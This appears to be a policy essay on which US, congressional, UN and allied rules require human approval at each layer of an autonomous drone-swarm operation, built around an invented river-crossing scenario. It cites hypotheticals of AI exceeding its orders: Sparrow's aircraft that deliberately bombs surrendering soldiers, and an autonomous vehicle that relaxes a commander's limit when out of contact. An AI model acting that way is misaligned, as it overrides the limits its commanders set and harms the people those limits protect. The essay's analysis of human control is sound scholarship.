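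The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex.

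### Supply software and the orchestrator

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also leaves out cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that are unguided or manually guided.

The directive fairly clearly does not require a person at any layer of the supply table. The software that forecasts battery use is not a weapon system, and a self-driving truck that delivers the batteries is an unarmed platform, even if it carries munitions as cargo.

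A lawyer could make two weak arguments that the directive covers supply. First, it takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and that definition includes the related equipment, materials and services a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. Second, it lists "logistics support" among the things the military services must develop so that their weapons allow human judgment. A force that regularly left its drones without enough battery for a second look might be failing in that duty. Even if this second argument succeeded, the force would only have to supply the drones better, and nobody would have to approve a forecast or the decision to send the last crate to another battalion.

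Some broader rules do apply to supply software. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reproduces, require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for AI capabilities generally. The defence act for 2026 also requires a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, due in June 2027, and an assessment of every major system by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A forecasting program used across an army would probably qualify, but an orchestrator that a few battalions were testing might not. Even when a system qualifies, the assessment covers the software and does not require a person to take part in the supply decisions made overnight.

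The orchestrator is harder to classify under the rules, because it carries no weapon but decides what armed drones do. Whether the rules cover it depends partly on whether a person approves the attacks.

If nobody does, the directive almost certainly applies. Under its definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is "a person". An orchestrator can't be the operator, so drones that attack the targets it assigns don't qualify as semi-autonomous. Together, the drones and the orchestrator are an autonomous weapon and need the senior review. A company might argue that neither its orchestrator nor its drones both select and engage targets. That argument conflicts with the definitions, and accepting it would let a manufacturer avoid the review for any autonomous weapon by putting selection and engagement in separate systems.

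The classification is less certain if the commander approves every attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones selected and choose when to fire, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select. On this reading, the orchestrator may show the commander three trucks out of twelve and the system stays semi-autonomous. It would then not need the senior review, but it must still meet the general requirements on testing, displays and human judgment. A lawyer could object that the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and that the software did most of the identifying before the commander saw anything. The first reading fits the text better, but the directive doesn't specify how much time or information the commander needs to keep control of the decision.

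The directive constrains the orchestrator least when it only plans. When the orchestrator moves an unarmed drone with a thermal camera from the village road to the ford, it selects no target. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is a function of the larger weapon system or ordinary planning outside it. Under either reading, moving the drone gives the commander a worse view of the next truck.

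A wartime case suggests that serious mistakes can happen before anyone selects a target. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on a missile strike in the US war with Iran that hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argues that people had failed to update a database, and that the old information led the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, to the school. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. This is one scholar's reading of a disputed event, but if it is right, a rule about selecting targets would have applied only after the decisive mistake.

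CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that this would need a new definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again. To cover the orchestrator, the update would at least have to settle whether software that shapes what a person can choose is part of the weapon.

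### The revision and the 2027 defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* cites the rapid development of AI as the reason, calls for systems that respect the chain of command, and tells the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable and asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. By law it must notify the defence committees of any change, but that notice need not be public.

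In June the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put much of the 2023 policy into law through its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or stop them, and include a fail-safe for manual control. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. The bill would also bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

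The records could matter most for the orchestrator, because if something went wrong at the river that night, investigators could find out why the software showed the commander one truck and not another. The requirement for a way to stop is more ambiguous. A strict reading would make it hard to field a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its link, while a looser one would accept any drone with a working stop command, even if the signal can't reach it.

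The bill would make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for testing, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer attribute the "ultimate human responsibility" measure to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association says the text comes mainly from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

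O'Shaughnessy and Oyer also report that the amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the kill chain, which probably overstates its effect. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from dropping the human-judgment standard on its own, but that standard already allows weapons that select and engage targets without a person. The same Senate text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

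The House Armed Services Committee's version goes further and would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension would probably bring the orchestrator's planning under the directive even where no weapon is involved. Supply software would still fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon counted a battery forecast as mission planning.

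A separate bipartisan bill would also write human oversight into federal law (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). One of its backers, Representative Don Beyer, said no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. That principle, like most of the proposals, concerns the attack. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) find that the measures before Congress still leave important gaps in protecting civilians, partly because autonomous weapons are only one of the military's uses of AI.

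None of the provisions for 2027 was law by mid-November. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards into the final version (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's mid-November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the defence bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on one text.

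### The UN text and other governments' policies

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts took over the work in 2017. The group's draft of May 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", which many other governments and campaigners prefer. States would apply this standard partly by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits resemble the engagement limits in the river commander's order, so a person could meet much of the standard by setting them before the drones took off.

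The draft may cover an orchestrator more easily than the American directive does. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technological components that can identify or select a target and engage it. Software that assigns targets to armed drones fits that description regardless of which component counts as the weapon, but supply software still does not.

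The group was due to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Member governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop the draft from becoming a treaty. Until governments adopt something binding, the draft adds nothing to the duties the river commander already has under the law of war.

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is weaker than "control" and leaves open whether a person must approve each attack. Australia told the UN group in 2019 that it controls weapons through a series of steps, from legal review and design through testing and training to rules of engagement and targeting procedures. Australia's approach comes closest to addressing where a person decides at each layer, but a long series of checks can hide the fact that nobody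 had a real choice at the decisive step.

NATO's 2021 AI principles are the broadest of these texts because they apply to AI throughout allied defence, including battery-forecasting programs, and not only to weapons. They call for clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, each ally decides what "appropriate" means for a forecast, and the principles don't require anyone to approve one.

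China supports a ban but defines the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In a paper to the UN group in 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. It accepted other highly autonomous weapons if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on these terms would constrain China little. The test for acceptable weapons is more demanding. The river swarm would pass it while the link worked, but once jamming started, nobody could suspend the drones that were out of contact.

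Suppliers also set limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, came into conflict with the Pentagon over the company's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's memorandum now requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

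### Which rule requires a person at which layer

The table applies these texts to the river. The middle column covers proposals that Congress had not passed by mid-November.

| Layer | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Bills for 2027 | UN draft and other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon twice, unless it is exempt or has a waiver | Senate: the same review, by law | Australia counts legal review and testing as part of human control |
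| Rules of engagement | People already decide; users must follow the rules | Senate: the same | People already decide |
| Mission order | Yes: commanders judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Senate: yes, with "ultimate human responsibility" | UN: yes, through limits on targets, time, area and scale |
| Orchestrator | Yes if it assigns targets; open to dispute if it only plans | Senate: records of target selection. House committee: planning covered too | UN: yes if it is part of a combination that selects and engages targets. NATO: general responsibility only |
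| Coordination inside the swarm | No approval; testers must look for unexpected group behaviour | Senate: a person must be able to supervise and intervene | China: a person must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon |
| Single vehicle | Operators can switch functions on and off if it is armed; nothing if it is unarmed | Senate: a fail-safe for manual control of covered systems | Nothing specific for unarmed vehicles |
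| Attack | A person selects the target only if the weapon is semi-autonomous | Senate: a way to stop the attack, but no approval of each one | UN and Britain: depends on the context |
| All layers of supply | No person; only the general AI principles | No person, unless "mission planning" includes supply | NATO: general responsibility, but no approval |

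## The case for a human decision on every attack

None of these rules requires a person to approve every attack by a drone swarm. Some philosophers and campaigners think a person should have to, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, partly agrees. They argue from the law, the need for someone to answer for each death, and the dignity of the person killed. The arguments don't all support the same rule, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

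### How strict the demand is

The philosopher Peter Asaro takes the strictest position. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), he argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force without "human determinations of its moral and legal legitimacy in each and every case". Under this rule, someone would have to judge each truck at the river before it was attacked.

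The organisations that lead the campaign for a treaty ask for less than a human decision on every attack. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, but one of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The others could attack without further approval, but only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present and a person can step in. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* would ban all weapons that use sensors to target people, and any that do not allow meaningful human control. Meaningful human control means roughly that a person understands the weapon's use well enough, and can intervene in time, to answer for it. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, wants the same two bans.

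Asaro's rule would require a person to approve an attack on a tank that a drone finds in an empty desert, while the other proposals might not. None of the proposals would let a drone select a soldier on foot as a target by itself. At the river, villagers use the road and an army truck can look like a farmer's, so the ICRC's limits would require a person to select each truck.

*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* traces how the campaign against these weapons moved from calling for a ban to calling for meaningful human control. It also points out that some older moral arguments still support a stricter reading of that phrase.

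### What the law asks someone to judge

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal argument. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, but a farmer's truck that soldiers have borrowed meets it only while they are using it. If drones detect soldiers in the truck at midnight and it returns at 2 a.m. carrying the farmer's family, it is a civilian vehicle again, although it looks the same.

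A person's status can change even faster. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but in sensor data a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The commander must also weigh an attack's likely civilian harm against its military advantage, and both can change within minutes.

The ICRC does not conclude that the law requires separate approval for each shot. In its view, which some governments dispute, each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can judge the strike after that. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore make sure that every strike it could make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period. An officer may be able to do this for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but the river commander cannot do it for every truck that might come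 down the village road before four. By approving attacks one at a time, the commander can wait to judge each truck until it appears.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, which counts against relying only on the mission order. It is particularly doubtful about complex swarms, and thinks one that relies on machine learning would probably be unlawful in itself if the commander can predict the group's behavior only in terms of probabilities.

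The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that soldiers are often poor judges too. According to *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016), Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or anger, can take more risks to be sure of a target, and need only do better than soldiers actually do. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes such weapons, concedes that software may reliably tell tanks, warships and aircraft from civilian vehicles within a limited area. But he rejects the comparison with the average soldier, because someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that others kill three.

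Sparrow recognises that this answer works only for people who care about more than the number of civilians killed. Villagers might well prefer whichever attacker kills fewer of them, but he replies that choosing between two threats is hardly consent.

So part of the legal case rests on the flaws of software and will weaken as the software improves. The rest relies on the law placing these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who the ICRC insists are people. Better recognition software could help commanders carry out these duties, but commanders would still be responsible for them.

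### Someone to answer for the death

Sparrow's best-known argument, in *Killer Robots* (2007), is about responsibility. He imagines an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

It is hard to say who should face trial here. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted everything it would do. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land wide. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child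 soldier, who can choose whom to shoot but is too young to bear the blame. Philosophers now call this difficulty in assigning blame the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a similar argument from criminal law. Commanders are responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a commander may be unable to foresee what an opaque system will do, and cannot punish it afterwards.

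Müller takes the opposite view in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, arguing that these weapons leave responsibility with humans and make it easier to hold people to account for war crimes. Another argument is that a weapon is a tool, however complicated, and anyone who uses it recklessly is to blame. A government could go further and hold commanders liable for everything their weapons do, even when they are not at fault. Sparrow objects that this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control.

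By 2016 he accepted that the argument might depend on a demanding idea of autonomy. The river drones fall well short of it, since they bid for tasks using a formula that somebody wrote. If they killed a farmer, the difficulty would be that too many people had contributed without any of them deciding to attack that truck. The contributors would be the soldiers who supplied the training images, the engineers who chose the auction, and whoever let a battery forecast change *w*.

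If the commander approves each attack, at least one person has decided to carry it out. But Sparrow noted in 2007 that approval might not settle who is responsible. He describes fighter pilots who rely on icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is to blame when a label is wrong. A commander who sees only the three trucks that the orchestrator picked out of twelve is in much the same position.

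### Killing someone nobody considered

The dignity argument would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote that when machines decide whom to attack, people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). On this view, the way the decision is made is wrong, because someone who understands what a life is worth should think about the target's life before ending it.

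Sparrow develops the idea in his 2016 paper by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. If a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have decided that this person should die. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at a place 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there either, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Sparrow raises both examples himself and admits they weaken the argument if the robot is only a tool.

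He ends up relying on what people take an act to mean. Mutilating a corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though the dead don't suffer, and he thinks most people see killing by robot the same way. He grants that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than their critics might like. A response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones.

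The dignity argument also fits poorly with the treaty proposals. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons triggered by people or by a target profile that represents people. A tank's profile represents a vehicle, so a drone could still select and attack a crewed tank without any human having considered the crew. Asaro's rule fits the argument better, but it would forbid some attacks on crewed warships that the ICRC would allow.

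Under this argument, a person's approval is enough only if they think about who is in the truck. A commander who taps "yes" on a box around a blurred shape has hardly done that.

### Ninety seconds at the river

Suppose a truck crosses the ford at twenty to three and the software marks it as military. It is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, so in 90 seconds it will reach a wood 750 metres away, where the drones will lose it.

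To make these judgments, the commander needs to know what the vehicle is, who is in it, who is near it and how old the picture is. The ordinary camera on the drone following the truck shows a dark shape with a canvas back. Drone A has the thermal camera, but it is at the far end of its search area and needs 60 seconds to reach the truck. The commander then needs perhaps 15 seconds to look and decide. If an armed drone set off only after the decision, it would take another 20 seconds and arrive five seconds too late. The commander can avoid this by having the armed drone follow the truck during the wait, with an order not to attack.

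The thermal picture shows eleven people sitting in the back of the truck, several of them small. The commander refuses the attack. The rest of the order would have allowed it, because the truck was on the east bank and more than 300 metres from the village, and it was before four o'clock.

Some cases would be harder. If most of the passengers were soldiers and two were villagers, the commander would have to weigh the villagers' lives against the advantage of stopping the soldiers. If the picture were too poor to tell, the legal presumption that such a truck is civilian would favour letting it go, and some of the trucks let go will be carrying ammunition.

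The commander must also be able to call off an attack after approving it, for example if children climb out of the targeted truck when the drone is five seconds away. Human Rights Watch (2023) defends the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevents harm.

### When jamming cuts the link

All of this depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam just when the commander needs it. Sparrow acknowledged in 2007 that the link would be an obvious weak point and an early target. CSIS finds that most of today's drones crash or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts them off from the operator. If the battalion never attacks without live approval, the enemy can protect every truck at the ford by parking a jammer there.

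Supporters of human approval can accept that drawback and say that drones without a link should not attack. The battalion might still have artillery and an observer who can see the road. If it doesn't, its own soldiers will face whatever the trucks deliver. Better links can reduce the problem. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

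Another answer is for a person to approve the attack before the link fails. Some first-person-view drones in Ukraine allow this with automatic terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it in the video. Software on the drone then tracks the marked object and steers into it, even if the link fails on the final approach. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target chosen beforehand. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

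Terminal guidance resolves the objection if the jamming starts after a person has looked properly at the truck, though the approval then comes earlier. If the drone locks on 20 seconds before impact, the truck travels nearly 170 metres in that time and could draw level with a family on foot. With the link down, nobody could call the drone off. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and armies may lawfully fire artillery. A person has still judged this particular truck, which is most of what the legal and dignity arguments require.

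Having a pilot mark the target doesn't help if the enemy is already jamming the ford when the truck arrives, because the truck won't appear on the pilot's screen. It also doesn't leave the decision with the pilot if the software changes targets. If the truck passes under some trees and the drone attacks the next vehicle that comes out, the software has chosen the target, even though the pilot marked one. Automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, so a designer who wanted a drone to look for a substitute would already have much of the technology.

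### A faster opponent

Sparrow expected human approval to last only for the "short-to-medium term" because he thought combat would become too fast for a person to decide. Weapons that waited for approval would lose to those that didn't, and once one country had the faster kind, others would have a strong reason to follow. CSIS makes the related policy argument that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from each engagement.

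How much speed matters depends on the target. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, so navies already use automatic guns under human supervision, and the ICRC does not seek to ban them. Asaro's rule covers lethal force, so it would presumably let drones shoot down other drones without human approval. Without the human check, the swarm at the river would have attacked more than a minute sooner and killed eleven villagers.

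The ICRC also argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from taking precautions. If the attacker could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may require it. But what counts as "feasible" depends on military circumstances, which weakens the argument. An army that expected to lose by waiting would say that waiting was not feasible.

A treaty would address the problem directly by slowing both sides. Sparrow thought it might be the only way to keep autonomous weapons out of use, and Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating one. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks governments to start negotiations in 2027. Governments set a precedent when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. But the ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines remain in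 use despite their ban, partly because military powers will not give them up before their rivals do. A rule requiring human approval would be harder to police than either ban, because a drone's approval gate can be switched on or off, and an inspector could not tell which by looking at the drone.

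## The case for putting judgment in the commander's order and plan

Some people who want humans to be accountable for the actions of armed drones think the moment of attack is a poor time for judgment. They want the commander to make the important decisions before launch, when there is time to think, lawyers are within reach and the radios work. The drones would then act within those decisions, and nobody would have to approve each attack. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI system asks a person to approve a strike, it is "far too late". At the river, the orchestrator has already selected which trucks to show the commander by then, and the supply software has set how long the drones can keep looking.

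### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier papers by Merel Ekelhof, co-author of the UN study of swarms, and another researcher, Eklund. Each researcher identified four common elements in definitions of meaningful human control. The operator must have training and good information, as well as the means and time to intervene. The machine must behave predictably, and somebody must be accountable for it from design to disposal. Meaningful human command keeps most of these elements but drops the requirement that a person always be able to intervene.

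Advocates of meaningful human command object to requiring constant supervision because it defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. Constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can attack, and it slows down a force that bought the machines partly to act faster than its opponent. Under meaningful human command, engineers and officers first test the machine and certify the range of behaviour within which it may act. The commander then sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk.

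A machine that receives a mission may also split it up and delegate the pieces to other machines, as the orchestrator at the river does. The theory therefore covers a swarm as well as a single vehicle. With this delegation, the commander's intent may pass through several programs before it reaches a drone.

In their story of the self-driving vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital, the commander limits delay but also tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. The vehicle repeats back the mission, the route and the main limits, much as Sherman did for Grant. When it can't reach the commander about the detour, it relaxes the 5 per cent limit to serve the wider purpose. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, the quality armies want in a subordinate.

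Relaxing a limit that protects a timetable is reasonable when the purpose is to save a patient. It would be alarming if a drone at the river relaxed the 300-metre limit around the village. Both limits appear in an order as a number with a condition attached, so the commander has to mark the ones that the machine may never relax. The story leaves out this distinction, which matters far more for weapons than for ambulances.

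Hepworth and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons don't create a responsibility gap, because a chain of people always decides to deploy them. Their argument identifies the people involved, but it doesn't show that blaming any of them would be fair, which was Sparrow's question.

### Advance directives

Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, had already used the term in a chapter also called *Meaningful human command*, but with a different model, the advance care directive. A patient signs this document to tell doctors what treatment to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes similar "advance control directives" for machines that people cannot usefully supervise while they act.

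Each directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, its permitted missions, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The simulation would slow down a fast swarm so that a person could follow each decision, and speed up an undersea drone's long patrol so that nobody's attention wandered.

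Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to state the purpose and leave the method to the machine. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and branches authorised in advance. Such orders are closer to what Australian doctrine calls prescriptive command and carry the same danger. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

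The medical comparison also counts against the proposal, as Devitt acknowledges. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence shows that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and an earlier conversation rarely covers the choice doctors end up facing. Devitt replies that armed forces can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that the machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind. The restriction is an advantage, but the machine's inability to change its mind is less reassuring, because people often change their minds for good reasons.

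### What a bomber pilot decides

People who want control at the moment of attack often assume that pilots have it today. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog, Ekelhof checks this assumption against a routine bombing mission, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

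Ekelhof thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether this pilot has meaningful control, because control is spread among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions. The better question is whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. Ekelhof's later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), concludes that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

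The example shows that a person at the trigger may add little. It is weaker support for letting a swarm select its own targets, because people chose and checked that particular compound, and a compound does not move. If the river commander authorises attacks on a class of vehicle, a drone may hit one that nobody has looked at. Ekelhof also notes that the pilot's legal role may be very different when a target appears unexpectedly, as every vehicle at the river does.

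Spreading control in this way may be close to what the term first meant. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by someone who briefed governments on the idea, says the earliest version did not require physical control over a weapon and describes human control as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war". The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* also emphasises the commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon in a particular operation, and says the law of war already requires good information for that decision. If both are right, the dispute between command and control is partly about words, and the real disagreement is over what a person must still be able to do after launch.

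### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for telling whether a plan made in advance still leaves anyone in control.

Tracking requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system would detect any children in the truck and hold back, and it would not report children who were not there. A good record so far is not enough to establish tracking. In one of their examples, software appeared to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it was relying on the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, recognition software at the river might pass its trials because all the army trucks in the images had canvas backs, and then label a farmer's canvas-backed truck as military.

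Tracing requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the engineers know that their software misidentifies some trucks but consider its use the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the software.

Both conditions allow people to decide early. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a commander can be responsible at three in the morning for limits set at midnight. So Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not accept Asaro's view that control always requires a human decision close to each attack.

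However, they also reject the argument that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough. The commander would need to understand how accurate the weapon is, how it behaves in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how fast somebody could switch it off. Procedures can require this understanding, but following them doesn't provide it. In 2018 they concluded that a robot of the time would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Recognition software has since improved, so that conclusion needs retesting, but the commander would still need the same understanding.

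Having a weapon under human control does not make an attack right. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the law of war to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that in this case the weapon is under control and the commander is guilty.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, rank reasons by how closely they govern a machine's behaviour. Social norms and values are the most distant, followed by a person's plans, and then by immediate intentions such as braking or turning. They discuss a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a stop when he failed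 to react to its warnings.

An approval gate can fail in much the same way. It may ensure that no drone attacks without a commander's "yes", but a commander who sees only a blurred truck and has a few seconds to decide may approve a strike that kills villagers the commander meant to spare. This supports putting the aim of sparing them into the system beforehand. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also warn against saying that people are in control when they give only a general plan and hold "very loose reins".

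Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a problem for both conditions, which is that a person's reasons may not favour any single action. The river commander wants to save batteries and also wants the thermal camera over the village road, and may never have ranked the two. When the drones swapped places at two o'clock, they followed the ranking set by the weight *w*. The commander can't point to a reason for the swap, because nobody decided how much a clear view of the road was worth.

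### An order for the river

The commander can settle some of this in writing. Suppose the brigade is withdrawing along the east bank and needs until four o'clock to get clear. The invented order below lets the drones attack some vehicles without further approval.

| Part of the order | What the commander writes | What this settles | What it leaves to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay enemy armour until the brigade is clear | Why the drones are there | Whether one more attack would help |
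| Area | The east bank from the ford to the wood, at least 300 metres from the village | No attack near the houses | Where on that stretch to attack |
| Hours | 01:00 to 04:00 | No attack once the brigade should be clear | The moment of each attack |
| Vehicle types | Tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles | No attack on a truck or car without approval | Whether a particular shape is a tracked armoured vehicle |
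| Maximum | Four attacks, one at a time | How many attacks the drones can make on their own | Which four vehicles |
| Stop | On recall; when the brigade reports that it is clear; in fog; if the crew climbs out; if anyone is on foot within 100 metres of the target | When permission ends or pauses | Whether the drones detect the fog or the person |
| Ask | Before attacking a truck, making a fifth attack or moving the thermal camera off the village road. No answer means no | Silence never counts as permission | Whether a doubtful vehicle counts as a truck |

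The drones may select tanks by themselves, so the system would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive and would normally require the senior review. The limits also create a military weakness, because an enemy who discovered the rule about people on foot could protect each tank by having soldiers walk beside it.

Under this order, the commander would still have to decide about the canvas-backed truck that crossed at twenty to three, with only ninety seconds and a thermal picture. If the link were down, the truck would pass, whether it carried villagers or ammunition. The order therefore settles only the easiest decision in advance, the one about armoured vehicles. Even for those, the ICRC would want no civilians present and a person able to step in.

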